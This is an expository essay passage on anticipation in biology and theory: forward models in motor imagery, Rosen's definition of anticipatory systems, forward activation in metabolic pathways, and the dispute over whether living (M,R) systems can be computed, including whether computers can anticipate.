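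Grush proposes that the brain imagines a movement by setting *K* to 0 and keeping the commands from reaching the muscles. It then receives the sensations that the movement would have produced. He contrasts this with the view that activity in the motor areas is enough for imagery. His proposal is like a pilot using a flight simulator, where the instruments respond to the controls, while motor activity alone is like a pilot waving both hands in an empty room.

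His clearest example is a robot called Murphy, which Bartlett Mel described in 1988. Murphy had an arm with three joints and a camera that fed a grid of 64 by 64 units. As the arm moved around obstacles, each unit learned to predict its next input from the current image and the command. Murphy could then disconnect the arm and the camera and use the grid as a small-scale model in Craik's sense, trying out movements and backing up when the simulated arm hit something. When it found a successful route, it carried it out with the real arm in one go.

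Evidence from people is less direct. Grush points out that patients who cannot move a phantom limb often had a paralysed limb before the amputation. During the paralysis, a forward model would have learned that no command moved the limb, and it would go on predicting this afterwards. The pattern has exceptions, and his source for it was a personal communication. More recently, *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* used a task in which people try to reproduce a force on one finger by pressing with another. They normally press too hard, because the force they produce themselves feels weaker. It concluded that imagining the press also generates a prediction of the touch. *Audiomotor prediction errors drive speech adaptation* (2026) reports that people adjust their speech in response to prediction errors even without overt movement.

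### Filters or models

A circuit can compensate for delay without representing the thing it controls. *World Statistics Drive Learning of Cerebellar Internal Models in Adaptive Feedback Control* (2020) describes a simulated cerebellum trained to keep the eyes steady on a moving scene, with no assumptions about what the cerebellum does. The trained simulation resembled a lag compensator, a generic engineering filter, more than it resembled the mechanics of the eye. The researchers cautioned that their simulation was too simple to settle the matter.

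A circuit can be both a filter and a model. A Kalman filter, for example, contains a model of the process it tracks. The important difference is that a circuit that only reshapes error signals has no input once the senses are disconnected, while a forward model can keep running on copies of commands. A simple filter may be enough for an eye reflex, but it would not explain how Murphy plans a route.

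Mangalam (2025), in *The illusion of internal models in biological movement*, rejects the whole approach. He argues that an internal model would need an inner interpreter to read it, that decades of research have failed to locate such a model in the nervous system, and that almost any behaviour can be redescribed as the work of a model. The objection about an interpreter is weak, because in the worked example *p* enters the subtraction that sets the next command without anyone reading it.

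Mangalam is right that fitting a model to behaviour proves little, as the example of the two runners on the same path showed. But experiments can disprove claims about particular circuits. *Ground-truth encoding of self-motion in the primate cerebellar nodulus and uvula* (2026) reports that cells in one part of the cerebellum responded to active head movements much as they did to passive ones. Their activity did not change when the animal issued a motor command but its head was held still. These cells do not subtract expected sensations, so that cannot be the job of the whole cerebellum.

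Part of the disagreement is about how much structure a model needs. Grush allows a forward model to be just a lookup table of past commands and their results, although he thinks the brain's models probably have parts that correspond to variables such as the angle of the elbow. Unlike a card of starting times for the heating, which lists what to do in each situation, even a lookup table lists what would happen after each command, so a controller could still use the table if its goal changed.

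## Rosen's definition of an anticipatory system

Researchers who study forward models ask whether a particular circuit, usually in the cerebellum, predicts the results of movements. Rosen asked more generally how a system that contains a predictive model behaves differently from one that does not. His interest owed much to human planning. In 1972 he was a visiting fellow at the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in California, among political scientists, economists and historians who worried about how plans go wrong. People often change course because they predict a result, before anything has happened to them, and Rosen concluded that theories of stimulus and response could not explain this. He came to believe that organisms work the same way.

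In 1985, Rosen defined an anticipatory system as one "containing a predictive model of itself and/or of its environment". The model allows the system to change state at one instant "in accord with the model's predictions pertaining to a later instant". Ron Chrisley quotes this definition in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*.

The word "containing" excludes a farmer who brings in the hay after hearing a weather forecast on the radio. The farmer acts on a prediction, but the model that produced it runs on a computer elsewhere. The farmer and the weather service together would qualify. The model may concern the system's surroundings or the system itself, as in animals that secrete digestive enzymes before they eat, a case included in *Biological Prescience* (2021), a review of anticipation in organisms. A change of state can be a movement, growth or a change in the speed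 of a chemical reaction, so the definition does not require a nervous system. The model's predictions also do not have to be accurate.

Rosen also used "anticipatory" in a stricter sense, for a paradoxical kind of system whose present change depends on the future itself. He studied the model-based kind as a substitute because, with a good model, it behaves in many ways like the strict kind. Later writers sometimes combine the two senses. *Biological Prescience*, for example, reports Rosen's definition as a system whose current state depends on a future state and which contains a model of itself that runs faster than real time. The dependence on a future state belongs to the strict sense, and the model belongs to the substitute.

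### The modelling relation

Rosen devoted much of his book to explaining what a model is. He began with a natural system, which is some part of the world, and a formal system, such as a set of equations with rules for deriving one statement from another. A modeler encodes some features of the natural system in the formal one, draws an inference there, and decodes the result into a prediction. The formal system is a model if the prediction matches what happens.

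Suppose a bath contains 10 cm of water and the tap adds 2 cm a minute. Encoding means measuring the depth and writing down 10. The inference adds 2 for each of the next 15 minutes, which gives 40. Decoding turns 40 back into an expectation about the bath, and a ruler will show in 15 minutes whether it was right. Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, a recent attempt to combine Rosen's theory with another theory of organisms, express the agreement as an equation. In slightly simpler notation,

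*e*(*T*(*x*)) = *M*(*e*(*x*))

Here *x* is the current state of the bath, *T* is the change made by 15 minutes of running water, *e* is the encoding, and *M* is the inference. Measuring the bath after those 15 minutes gives the same number as measuring it now and then calculating.

The encoding, inference and decoding match the three steps Craik found in thought. Rosen made the comparison with the outcome an explicit part of the relation. For an anticipatory system, he also required the inference to finish before the natural process does.

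Every encoding leaves things out. The number 10 carries no information about the temperature of the water or about a neighbour whose shower is about to weaken the flow. The calculation treats the bath as if nothing else could affect it, and Rosen's account of failure depends on this simplification.

### A system, its model and its effectors

Rosen's anticipatory system has three parts: an object system that changes over time, a model of it that runs faster than real time, and a set of effectors, devices that can act on the object system or on what reaches it from outside. The effectors receive the model's predictions. If the model enters a state that corresponds to trouble, the effectors change the object system before the trouble arrives.

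In the heating example, the room and its radiator are the object system, the warm-up calculation is the model, and the boiler switch is the effector. Rosen counts all three as parts of the anticipatory system, so the system is the whole heated house, not just the thermostat.

In a 1986 review that Mihai Nadin quotes in his introduction to the second edition of Rosen's book, E. Minch explains that reactive control corrects an existing deviation, while anticipatory control prevents a predicted one. Another reviewer, T. Vámos, who was interested in control theory, found nothing new in the book. He had a point about the arrangement of parts, since Smith's predictor already used a fast model to control a slow plant. But Rosen went much further by claiming that most living things have this arrangement.

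When the effectors succeed, the predicted event often does not happen. For example, a forecast that the room will be cold at seven turns out false because it triggered the heating. Comparing prediction with outcome is therefore fair only if the model accounts for the intervention, which is presumably why Rosen's effectors can also reset the model.

Soto-Astorga and Letelier think that this does not go far enough, because Rosen still compares the model with an environment that develops independently. Organisms partly make the environments they live in. The bacteria that first released oxygen into the air, for example, created the conditions in which oxygen-breathing life evolved. The two researchers describe the loop between an organism and its surroundings as

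*s*(*t* + *h*) = *σ*(*μ*(*π*(*s*(*t*)), *m*(*t*)))

The organism senses *s* and selects an action *π*. The action changes the surroundings *m* as *μ* describes, and *σ* turns the result into what the organism senses next. On this view, a model is successful if acting on it produces a world in which the model keeps working. Someone who crosses a meadow by the same path every day keeps the grass short there, so they keep finding the path they expect. Soto-Astorga and Letelier acknowledge that mathematicians have yet to show when such stable loops exist. Their proposal suits cases where the organism has a large effect on what it predicts. It suits other cases less well, such as a tree anticipating the first frost, because the tree cannot affect the date of the frost.

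The same paper restates Rosen's definition as four conditions. The system contains a model that captures only part of what it models. The model's present state encodes a later state of that thing. The system uses these predictions when it acts on that thing. The model also preserves some property of the system, such as an organism's ability to hold itself together. This last condition is stricter than the 1985 sentence and gives the system its own standard by which a prediction can count as a mistake.

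### Falling leaves and forward activation

One of Rosen's examples is a tree that sheds its leaves as the days shorten. Day length is a good signal because it changes the same way every year, while a warm week can interrupt the autumn cooling. In Rosen's interpretation, the tree contains a model that links short days to later cold, and it changes state according to the model's prediction.

Rosen's biochemical example is easier to examine in detail. Cells often make a substance in stages, with a different enzyme speeding up each stage. In forward activation, a substance from the beginning of the chain also activates an enzyme near the end. The current amount of the early substance indicates how much material will reach the later enzyme.

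*Feed-forward activation in a theoretical first-order biochemical pathway* (1996) analyses a chain of three stages, in which A₀ becomes A₁, A₁ becomes A₂, and A₂ becomes A₃. The environment determines the amount of A₀. The cell needs to keep A₂ at a fixed level, and A₀ does this by adjusting the enzyme that removes A₂. If each stage runs at a rate proportional to the amount of its starting material, with rate constants *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃, then

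rate of change of A₁ = *k*₁A₀ − *k*₂A₁

rate of change of A₂ = *k*₂A₁ − *k*₃A₂

A₂ stays at its required level, *s*, only if the cell removes it as fast as it forms, which means *k*₃ = *k*₂A₁/*s*. But the last enzyme receives its signal from A₀, not from A₁. Control is therefore perfect only if, after a change in A₀, the signal builds up exactly as A₁ does.

Suppose *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 1 per minute, the required level of A₂ is 1, and everything is steady until A₀ suddenly doubles from 1 to 2. The table shows the level of A₂ afterwards.

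| Last enzyme | Start | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min | 5 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old speed | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 1.80 | 1.96 |
| Doubles its speed at once | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Speeds up in step with A₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without activation, A₂ nearly doubles. An enzyme that responds immediately acts before the extra material arrives, so A₂ dips and then recovers. A₂ stays steady throughout only if the enzyme's activation reproduces the delay in the first part of the chain. A feedback mechanism that measured A₂ could respond only after A₂ had risen a little.

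A chemist could test whether the last enzyme responds to A₀ as a sign of what is coming. The test would use a substance that activates the last enzyme as much as a doubling of A₀ would, but that the first enzyme cannot convert. The last enzyme would double its speed even though no extra material arrived, and A₂ would fall to half its normal level.

### Failure without a broken part

A model has a fixed list of variables, but things outside the list can affect the real system. Soto-Astorga and Letelier explain Rosen's conclusion that a model can therefore protect a system only for a limited time, which he called temporal spanning. The world gradually diverges from the model, and the system eventually fails even though no component has malfunctioned.

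This can happen in the pathway if another reaction in the cell starts to supply A₁, adding 0.5 a minute, while A₀ stays at 1. The level of A₁ rises to 1.5. The last enzyme keeps its old speed because A₀ has not changed, so A₂ settles at 1.5, 50% more than the cell needs. Each enzyme would still work perfectly if tested separately. The fault is that the relation between A₀ and A₁ no longer holds. Rosen applied this idea to ageing.

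Trees face the same difficulty when the climate changes. Day length on the first of October is the same every year at a given place, but the date of the first frost varies. As autumns get warmer, a tree that relied on day length alone would lose weeks of growth, even though everything inside it worked as before.

Accurate predictions do not guarantee success either. In his work on planning, Rosen emphasised that one structure can perform several functions at once. Effectors that change a structure to prevent one problem may therefore disturb something else that depends on it, and the model may not include that side effect.

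A system lasts longer if it can correct its model. Judith Rosen points out that nothing within a model shows that the world has changed, and that many organisms cannot revise their models within a lifetime. She sees the human mind as a tool for finding and correcting faulty models quickly, instead of over many generations. Soto-Astorga and Letelier similarly describe learning as restoring the match between an organism and its surroundings, and they think Robert Rosen's theory does not naturally provide for this. That seems a little unfair, since his chapter on anticipatory systems has sections on adaptation and learning. But the simple pathway, unlike Smith's predictor, has no means of correction.

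### Anticipation at every level

Rosen held that "much, if not most" biological behaviour depends on models, at every level from molecules to cells, bodies and behaviour, and that social and political life depends on them even more clearly. He has no equivalent of the 1943 paper's ranking of orders of prediction, in which humans are probably at the top.

*Biological Prescience* supports the general point with experiments on the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. As the bacteria travel through the small intestine, they encounter the sugar lactose first and maltose later. Lactose switches on the genes for digesting both sugars, while maltose switches on only the genes for digesting maltose. Bacteria previously exposed to lactose also did better when grown on maltose. The review concludes that anticipation probably evolved very early and is not "a pinnacle of evolutionary innovation".

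For Rosen, human planning is one kind of anticipation among many. Judith Rosen argues that the mind can anticipate only because life already did. Anyone who wants foresight to distinguish planners from bacteria needs to add a condition to the 1985 definition, such as Craik's requirement that the organism try out alternatives and choose the best. A defender of Rosen could answer that a person and a bacterium differ in how much their models cover and how quickly they can change them, so no sharp boundary is necessary.

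### Chrisley's equation

Chrisley presents the usual formal version of the definition, in which a system's next state depends on its present state and on its present anticipation of the next one:

*S*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*S*(*t*), *S**(*t* + 1))

The asterisk marks an anticipation, so *S**(*t* + 1) exists at time *t* and may turn out to be wrong. Chrisley improves the notation because an anticipation involves two times, the time it is about and the time at which the system has it. On the 23rd of December someone can expect snow on the 25th, and on the 24th they can expect rain on the 25th instead. He writes *S**(*t* + 1, *t*) for the anticipation at time *t* of the state at time *t* + 1.

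The equation also describes a closed system that predicts only itself, although Rosen's definition allows for models of the environment. Chrisley adds the input *I*(*t*) that the system receives from outside:

*S*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*S*(*t*), *S**(*t* + 1, *t*), *I*(*t*))

A system that depends on inputs has to predict them to predict itself. Its outputs change its surroundings, which change its later inputs, so a sophisticated system also has to predict what it will do. This could start a regress of self-models, which Chrisley sets aside.

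The anticipations are also part of the system, so *S*(*t*) already includes *S**(*t* + 1, *t*). Listing both is redundant, and the equation reduces to a rule based on present conditions alone, as the thermostat's equations did. Every ordinary physical system obeys a rule like that. Chrisley offers another version that separates the anticipations from the rest of the state, but he also insists that the equation describe real causes, so a stone does not count as an anticipatory system just because someone describes it as one.

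Soto-Astorga and Letelier describe a reactive system as one whose future state follows from its present state and some fixed parameters, and they classify current AI systems, including language models, as reactive partly for this reason. By that standard, the forecasting thermostat and the biochemical pathway are reactive too. Their other requirement is more useful. An anticipatory system must contain a process that runs ahead of the world, and its behavior must depend on that process. They note that a falling rock also has a settled future, but its path does not depend on a model.

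### What makes a state an anticipation

Chrisley asks four questions about any inner state that supposedly anticipates something. What makes it an anticipation and not, for example, a memory? What makes it about a particular thing, such as a traffic light and not a clock? What makes it about a particular time? And what gives it its particular content, such as that the light will be green and not red?

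He answers the question about anticipation and memory by looking at how the system uses the state. If a state makes someone put out a hand in the right position to catch a ball, we can understand it as an anticipation of the ball.

The state's use alone does not determine which ball it is about. Philosophers often say that a thought is about a certain object because that object caused it. A future event cannot cause a present state, but Chrisley points out that the ball lasts through time, so the ball that will arrive in two seconds has already affected the catcher's eyes. Sometimes there is no such connection, as when someone expects a car in front of them on tomorrow's drive to work. They are thinking of whichever car happens to be there, not of a particular one.

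The time a state concerns depends on how the system uses the state and when the state occurs. The system's use of a state might determine that it concerns something two minutes ahead. If the state occurs at noon on Christmas Day, it then concerns 12:02 that day.

Chrisley considers the question about content the hardest. If a state is about whatever caused it, it cannot be about a later event, which may never happen. Evolutionary theories do better because they identify a state's content with the condition that accompanied the state in the organism's ancestors and explains why the state survived. If an animal's ancestors escaped because a certain nervous state regularly occurred 30 seconds before a predator attacked, the state can mean that a predator will be here in 30 seconds. It can also be wrong, since it may occur when no predator is coming.

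But the state could equally mean that a predator is now 30 seconds away. Chrisley worries that every anticipation could be reinterpreted this way as a description of the present, although he allows that the choice may not be important. It probably isn't for a single fixed response. The difference becomes clearer in a system that can use its description of the present to predict several later events, such as where the predator will be in 10 seconds and in 20, because the description and the forecast are then separate states.

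### Does the tree contain a model?

Natural selection can explain why trees drop their leaves before winter without assuming that a tree predicts winter. Trees that began to shut down when the days shortened survived the winter more often, and their descendants inherited the response. According to *Biological Prescience*, such responses are likely to evolve when one event reliably comes before another, preparation takes time, and starting early does more good than harm. *E. coli*, for example, enter a warm mouth before they reach the intestines, where there is little oxygen. When the temperature rises, the bacteria reduce the activity of genes for living with oxygen, even though there is still plenty of it. They can do this without any internal process that works out what the intestines are like.

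If the evolutionary theory of content is right, however, the inner state that short days produce in the tree is about winter, because that state survived as a result of winter following short days. The tree could then represent coming cold and still lack a model. Craik's definition requires a structure similar to that of the thing modelled, and Rosen's modelling relation requires an inference, but a single step from short days to falling leaves has very little structure.

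Rosen could reply that the chemical steps between the light and the leaf fall carry out the inference. But then every inherited response to an early cue would contain a model, and saying that most organisms have models would mean little more than that natural selection often favours early responses. Soto-Astorga and Letelier face a similar problem. They deny that a language model's summary of past correlations is a predictive model, yet natural selection also works by preserving responses to correlations. They answer that in an organism the model is a network of chemical signals that works within seconds or minutes, while the surroundings change over minutes or hours. But speed alone does not make such a network a predictive model, since a reflex is also fast and predicts nothing.

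Changing the prediction while leaving the cue alone is a more informative test. In the pathway that holds A₂ perfectly steady, some quantity must rise and fall in step with A₁ without receiving any signal from it. If an experimenter slowed that quantity down, the last enzyme would respond too late to every change in A₀. The quantity is a simple model of the first part of the chain, although it tracks the present level of A₁ and is predictive only in the sense that a rise in A₀ has not yet reached A₂. The basic description of the tree has no separate forecast between the day-length signal and the shedding, so one can alter the signal or block the shedding but has no prediction to change.

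Real trees are more complicated than Rosen's example. Brooklyn Botanic Garden's *How Do Trees Tell Time* explains that they keep time by light and darkness, but day length and temperature together predict the start of autumn poorly. According to Scientific American, Trevor Keenan and Andrew Richardson analysed about 20 years of observations from two American forests, along with satellite data, and found that the timing of spring also matters. If trees combined all these signals to estimate when the cold would come, there would be a much stronger case that they contain a model.

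Washington University in St. Louis reports that each degree Celsius of warming before the summer solstice makes trees' leaves start to age 1.9 days earlier, while each degree after the solstice prolongs the process by 2.6 days. A warm May is not an obvious sign of an early winter, so the earlier ageing looks more like a seasonal programme sped up by heat than a forecast. The researchers regard the switch at the solstice as an evolutionary adaptation that keeps growth in step with day length. The tree therefore seems closer to the heating timer than to the forecasting thermostat, although no person had to work out its timing in advance.

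## Rosen's argument that living systems cannot be computed

In *Life Itself* (1991), published six years after *Anticipatory Systems*, Rosen argued that what distinguishes living things is that they make and renew their own parts, and that no computer could fully reproduce this ability. For example, a tree and a heating timer may both follow a schedule without forecasting anything, but the tree grew by itself and keeps renewing its parts, while the timer was made in a factory. Some of Rosen's followers also conclude that a computer can only simulate anticipation, however well it predicts.

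### Metabolism and repair

Rosen wanted to describe what all organisms have in common, whatever their chemistry. His teacher Nicolas Rashevsky's motto for this approach was "Throw away the physics, keep the organisation" (quoted in Siekmann, 2017, *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity*). Rosen called his description a metabolism-repair system, or (M,R) system, and built it in three steps.

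Metabolism (*f*) turns materials from outside (*A*) into the cell's products (*B*). Chemically, *f* is mainly the cell's enzymes, which come out of their reactions unchanged.

Enzymes eventually break down, so the cell also needs a repair process, Φ, which makes new *f* out of *B*.

Whatever carries out the repair breaks down too, so something has to renew Φ. A further process could do this, but it would need yet another process to renew it, and so on without end. Rosen avoided the regress by giving the task to *B*, which the cell is already making:

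*B* = *f*(*A*), *f* = Φ(*B*), Φ = *B*(*f*)

| Product | Made from | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | *A* | *f* |
| *f* | *B* | Φ |
| Φ | *f* | *B* |

Rosen borrowed two terms from Aristotle. Wood is the material cause of a chair, and the carpenter is its efficient cause. In the cell, *A* is the material cause of *B*, and *f* is its efficient cause. Everything in the last column of the table also appears in the first, so the system makes all its own efficient causes. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation. A bakery is not closed, because it does not make its own ovens. A closed system still takes in food and energy, since *A* comes from outside.

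In *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) explain why Rosen thought this separated biology from physics. A physicist can explain a planet's position by its earlier position and a law of motion, but nothing in the solar system produces that law. An organism, however, produces *f* itself.

### Modelling and simulating

Rosen distinguished between modelling a system and simulating it. A simulation only has to give the right outputs for the right inputs, while in a model the steps in between must also match the causes at work in the real system. *Rosen's (M,R) System as an X-Machine* (Palmer, Williams and Gatherer, 2016) gives rocketry as an example of modelling, because engineers calculate a rocket's path from laws that cover everything affecting it. It classes weather forecasting as only simulation, because forecasters do not try to account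 for every influence on the weather.

Rosen takes the standard computer to be a Turing machine, an idealised device whose head reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. If such a machine simulates a cell, both the enzyme and the nutrient become strings of symbols, and the head makes every change to them. The enzyme, which is an efficient cause in the cell, therefore becomes only material that the computer operates on.

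### The argument

Rosen's proof is long and partly informal, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A living system is closed to efficient causation.
2. A mechanism is a system that a Turing machine can simulate, which means that the machine always halts with the answer after a finite number of steps.
3. In a mechanism, each function belongs to a separate part or state, so one can assemble an account of the whole from accounts of the parts.
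4. Nobody can assemble a closed loop of efficient causes from separate parts, because each part would need a further part to produce it, without end.
5. A living system is therefore not a mechanism, and no model that a computer can simulate captures the whole of it.

The fourth premise is easiest to understand from the two jobs of *B*, which is the raw material for *f* and also makes Φ. In a mechanism, different parts would do these jobs. But if we split *B* into a part that serves as material and a part that acts, something has to produce the acting part, and the regress that Rosen had stopped begins again.

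The conclusion concerns only the whole organism. Rosen and Louie both accepted that a mechanism can completely describe any single process within it.

### Whether cells are closed

To show that *B* could renew Φ, Rosen ran the repair process backwards. Suppose a cell could have either of two repair maps, Φ₁ and Φ₂. Given the same product *b*, Φ₁ makes the metabolism *f*₁ and Φ₂ makes *f*₂. Knowing *b* and *f*₁ is then enough to identify the repair map as Φ₁. So *b* determines a rule that leads from each metabolism back to its repair map, and Rosen treated *b* as carrying out this rule. The rule would not exist if both repair maps made *f*₁.

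Christopher Landauer and Kirstie Bellman disputed in 2002 that this construction was mathematically possible. Juan-Carlos Letelier and colleagues responded in 2006 with a simple arithmetic example, though it had little biological interest.

Siekmann thinks there was nothing to prove. A mathematician can choose any rule that leads from *f* to Φ and assign it to some member of *B*, but this choice of notation does not show that anything in a real cell carries out the rule. Siekmann therefore regards closure as a postulate that biologists should test on particular systems, not as a consequence of having metabolism and repair.

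The details of Rosen's loop look doubtful as biology. Mossio and colleagues point out that if Φ is something like the cell's nucleic acids, the cell needs enzymes to make it but does not make it out of enzymes, whereas the equation Φ = *B*(*f*) suggests that it does. Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr has since replaced metabolism and repair with fabrication and assembly in his (F,A) systems, which do not require Rosen's backward step. But cells do make their own enzymes, so something close to the first premise may well be true even if Rosen's derivation of it fails.

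### Machines and their parts

The third premise depends on two ways of describing a system. Chu and Ho (2006), in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, explain that an analytic model, in Rosen's sense, is a set of measurements. One such model of a car might give its speed and number of passengers, and another its mileage and fuel. Combining them gives a more detailed description. A synthetic model joins separate components into a larger system.

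Chu and Ho concluded that Rosen's central proof was wrong and that some of his main notions were ill defined. In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007), they identified two unjustified assumptions. Rosen had assumed that, for mechanisms, analysis simply reverses synthesis, and that a diagram of a machine's functions always has a more detailed counterpart made of measurements.

The assumption about analysis needs an argument, because dividing a description into measurements is different from dividing a machine into components. Speed, for example, is one of the measurements in the description of the car, but a mechanic cannot remove it.

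Louie declared the 2006 objections "null and void", and Chu and Ho replied in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines* (2007). Louie also protested that Rosen had called life noncomputable but had not called artificial life impossible. The distinction is useful because someone might one day build an organism out of new materials. But the proof about computers still needs a justification for the third premise, and the distinction does not provide one.

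### A circle that a program can solve

Mossio, Longo and Stewart attacked the regress in the fourth premise. They rewrote Rosen's equations in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that can express everything a Turing machine can compute. In this notation *fA* means *f* applied to *A*, and a function can take any function as its input, including itself. The equations become

*fA* = *B*, Φ*B* = *f*, *Bf* = Φ

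Substituting the first into the third gives Φ = (*fA*)*f*, and putting both into the second gives

*f* = ((*fA*)*f*)(*fA*)

The unknown *f* now appears on both sides, but a circular equation need not lead to a regress. The equation *x* = *x*/2 + 3 also defines *x* in terms of itself, and its solution is 6. Mathematicians call such a solution a fixed point, because applying the right-hand side to it leaves it unchanged. A standard procedure in the lambda calculus produces a fixed point for any function, so it produces an *f* that satisfies Rosen's equations.

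This proves that a computable solution exists, but, as Mossio and colleagues acknowledge, we learn nothing about metabolism from it. The solution is also empty. To evaluate *f*, a computer must first evaluate *f* applied to *A*, which requires *f* again, so it keeps expanding the definition and never returns a result.

This solution does not count as a simulation under Rosen's definition, which requires the machine to halt. Mossio and colleagues reply that the ordinary theory of computation includes programs that run forever. María Luz Cárdenas and colleagues defended the stricter definition in 2010, but the fourth premise fails even under that definition. Three programs can each print the next one and then stop: *f* prints *B*, *B* prints Φ, and Φ prints *f*. Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result about computation, guarantees that such programs exist. Mossio and colleagues suggest simulating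 organisms with three programs that write one another, although making them resemble real biochemistry would be much harder.

Cárdenas and colleagues also objected that the lambda-calculus version uses one symbol for both *B*, everything that metabolism produces, and *b*, the subset of those products that act as catalysts. The objection is fair if the equations are meant to describe a cell. But a separate symbol for the catalysts would only add another equation, and the lambda calculus can solve any finite number of such equations together.

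Other defenders, including Louie, argue that the loop is impredicative and therefore noncomputable. A definition is impredicative if it picks something out by referring to a collection that contains it. "The tallest person in the room" is an example, and measuring everyone there would identify that person. Mossio and colleagues deny that Rosen's loop is impredicative in the strict sense. They also cite System F, a formal system that is both impredicative and computable. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, who had used the argument from impredicativity themselves, later accepted that there was no necessary connection between impredicativity and noncomputability.

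### Simulated loops

Gatherer and Galpin (2013) simulated the loop directly in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, treating *A*, *B*, *f* and Φ as four kinds of molecule. Each reaction had its own catalyst, as in the table above, and all the molecules except *A* gradually broke down. With the supply of *A* held at 1,000 molecules, the system settled at about 495 molecules of *B*, 286 of *f* and 577 of Φ. With other settings, equations for the average behaviour also predicted a steady state, but in one run with random reactions, every reaction stopped at time 500.

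These results show that a computer can calculate how such a loop persists or fails, but Gatherer and Galpin did not regard them as a formal proof that the (M,R) system is computable. They expected the objection Louie had made to a similar program by J. A. Prideaux, that it merely simulated the system.

Palmer and colleagues tried to represent the whole loop as a single machine that changes state when it receives a signal from outside. This failed because each catalyst had to be both a signal to the machine and one of the machine's own states. They then represented every molecule as a small machine that exchanges messages with others, a design known as a communicating X-machine. This removed the self-reference, because each small machine received its signals from other machines. They concluded that Rosen was wrong to think the system could not be a machine of any kind.

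The same is true of real cells. Each enzyme molecule helps produce later molecules of the same kind, as earlier ones helped produce it, but none takes part in its own production. The supposedly endless regress is the cell's history, which runs back through its parent cell and earlier ancestors.

López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, extend the X-machine design to Hofmeyr's (F,A) systems but reach the opposite conclusion about computability. They call the result hypercomputational, meaning it can solve problems that no Turing machine can. Nothing in the construction supports this. If each catalyst can work three times, every small machine has 13 possible states. An ordinary computer could keep a list of 100 such machines and update them in turn, using a list of coin tosses for any random choices. It would only have to follow the states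 that actually occur. Going through every possible state of the system would take one processor over 300 million years, which is why Palmer and colleagues favour parallel hardware.

### The hardware

For Rosen, a model must have efficient causes that correspond to those of the real system. A Turing machine has only one efficient cause, its reading head, and no computer built so far produces its own reading head by running a program. Mossio and colleagues therefore accept that a computer cannot model closure in Rosen's sense, and claim only that it can simulate closure.

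The concession is true of present computers but supports Rosen's argument less than it seems to. A computer that calculates a rocket's path also has only one reading head, and it contains neither an engine nor gravity. If its program is still a model because its steps match the causes acting on the rocket, then a program whose steps match those of the metabolic loop should also be a model. If the hardware itself has to match, computers cannot model rockets either, and the conclusion is not specific to life.

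Mossio and colleagues leave open the possibility that life is noncomputable for some reason other than closure. For example, living cells are turbulent, and a computer working in discrete steps may be unable to follow a sufficiently chaotic process.

### Current defences

Some defenders now make a more modest claim. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) use "non-computable" to mean that an algorithm cannot fully describe how an organism produces the conditions of its own existence. They say they do not mean that simulation is impossible, and they present their claim as an interpretation. It is compatible with every program described above.

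In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) connect closure with anticipation. They take up a criticism from Korbak (2023), who objected that organisms do not exist as timeless diagrams and redrew the (M,R) system as a network of probabilities that unfolds over time. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that time is essential because each part of an organism works only for a while, and other parts must renew it before it fails. What happens in the cell now therefore affects whether it can survive later, which they regard as a primitive form of anticipation that needs no "separately installed predictor".

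This does not meet the foresight criterion. A cell that replaced its enzymes at a constant rate would stay ahead of their decay without any inner state corresponding to a later shortage. It would resemble the heating timer. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that more advanced organisms adjust their behaviour in light of possible futures, but this ability does not follow from self-renewal alone.

They also hold that closure does not depend on what a system is made of. An artificial system that renewed its own parts and met their other conditions could count as an agent. They attribute machines' continued need for human repair to current designs.

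Bishop and Nasuto (2026) take a stricter position in *From Maps to Metabolism*, which is mainly about consciousness. They think consciousness requires a living organisation or something equivalent to it. They credit Louie with a proof that closure is all or nothing, and infer that nobody can reach it by gradually adding mechanical parts.

The inference does not follow, because an open system can become closed even if closure is all-or-nothing. A line of people holding hands becomes a closed ring when the two people at the ends join hands. Likewise, a network of reactions can become closed when it gains its last missing catalyst. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson describe the origin of life this way, with closed chemical systems developing from open ones.

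### From life to anticipation

Even if Rosen's proof is sound and no computer can fully model a living system, it does not follow that a computer cannot anticipate. His 1985 definition of an anticipatory system requires a predictive model and behaviour that accords with the model's predictions, but it does not mention closure to efficient causation. The argument would exclude computers only with the further premise that a system must be closed in this way to be anticipatory.

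Research on closure supports, at most, the converse, that every closed system anticipates. Following Louie, Bishop and Nasuto describe anticipatory systems as a broader class than living ones, and allow that it might include an economy, a corporate strategy or an AI network. Yet they also write in the same paper that no purely reactive computational description can capture genuine anticipation. The two statements are compatible only if "genuine" anticipation requires more than the 1985 definition does, and that extra requirement then needs its own defence.

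One possible defence is that a predictive model belongs to a system only if the system makes and maintains it. Bishop and Nasuto think this distinguishes living anticipation, since outside agents build and maintain the models in an AI network. But Rosen's definition requires only that the system contain the model. A thermostat contains its warm-up rate whether an engineer entered the number or the device calculated it from past mornings.

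People can also have foresight without fully maintaining themselves. Someone whose kidneys have failed may depend on a dialysis machine, which their body did not make and cannot repair. If closure is all or nothing, this patient arguably lacks it, but can still plan next week's treatment. A defender might answer that the patient's brain still maintains its own predictive models. But maintaining those models is a much weaker condition than closure of the whole organism.

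Another possible defence of Rosen's argument draws on the philosopher John Searle's remark, quoted by Bishop and Nasuto, that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. Simulated anticipation, likewise, may not be real anticipation. However, a computer that simulates someone adding up a bill gets the actual total, and one that simulates a storm in advance produces an actual forecast. Anticipation, as Rosen defined it in 1985, is more like the total than the rain, since a thermostat that switches on a boiler because of its forecast is acting on a prediction.

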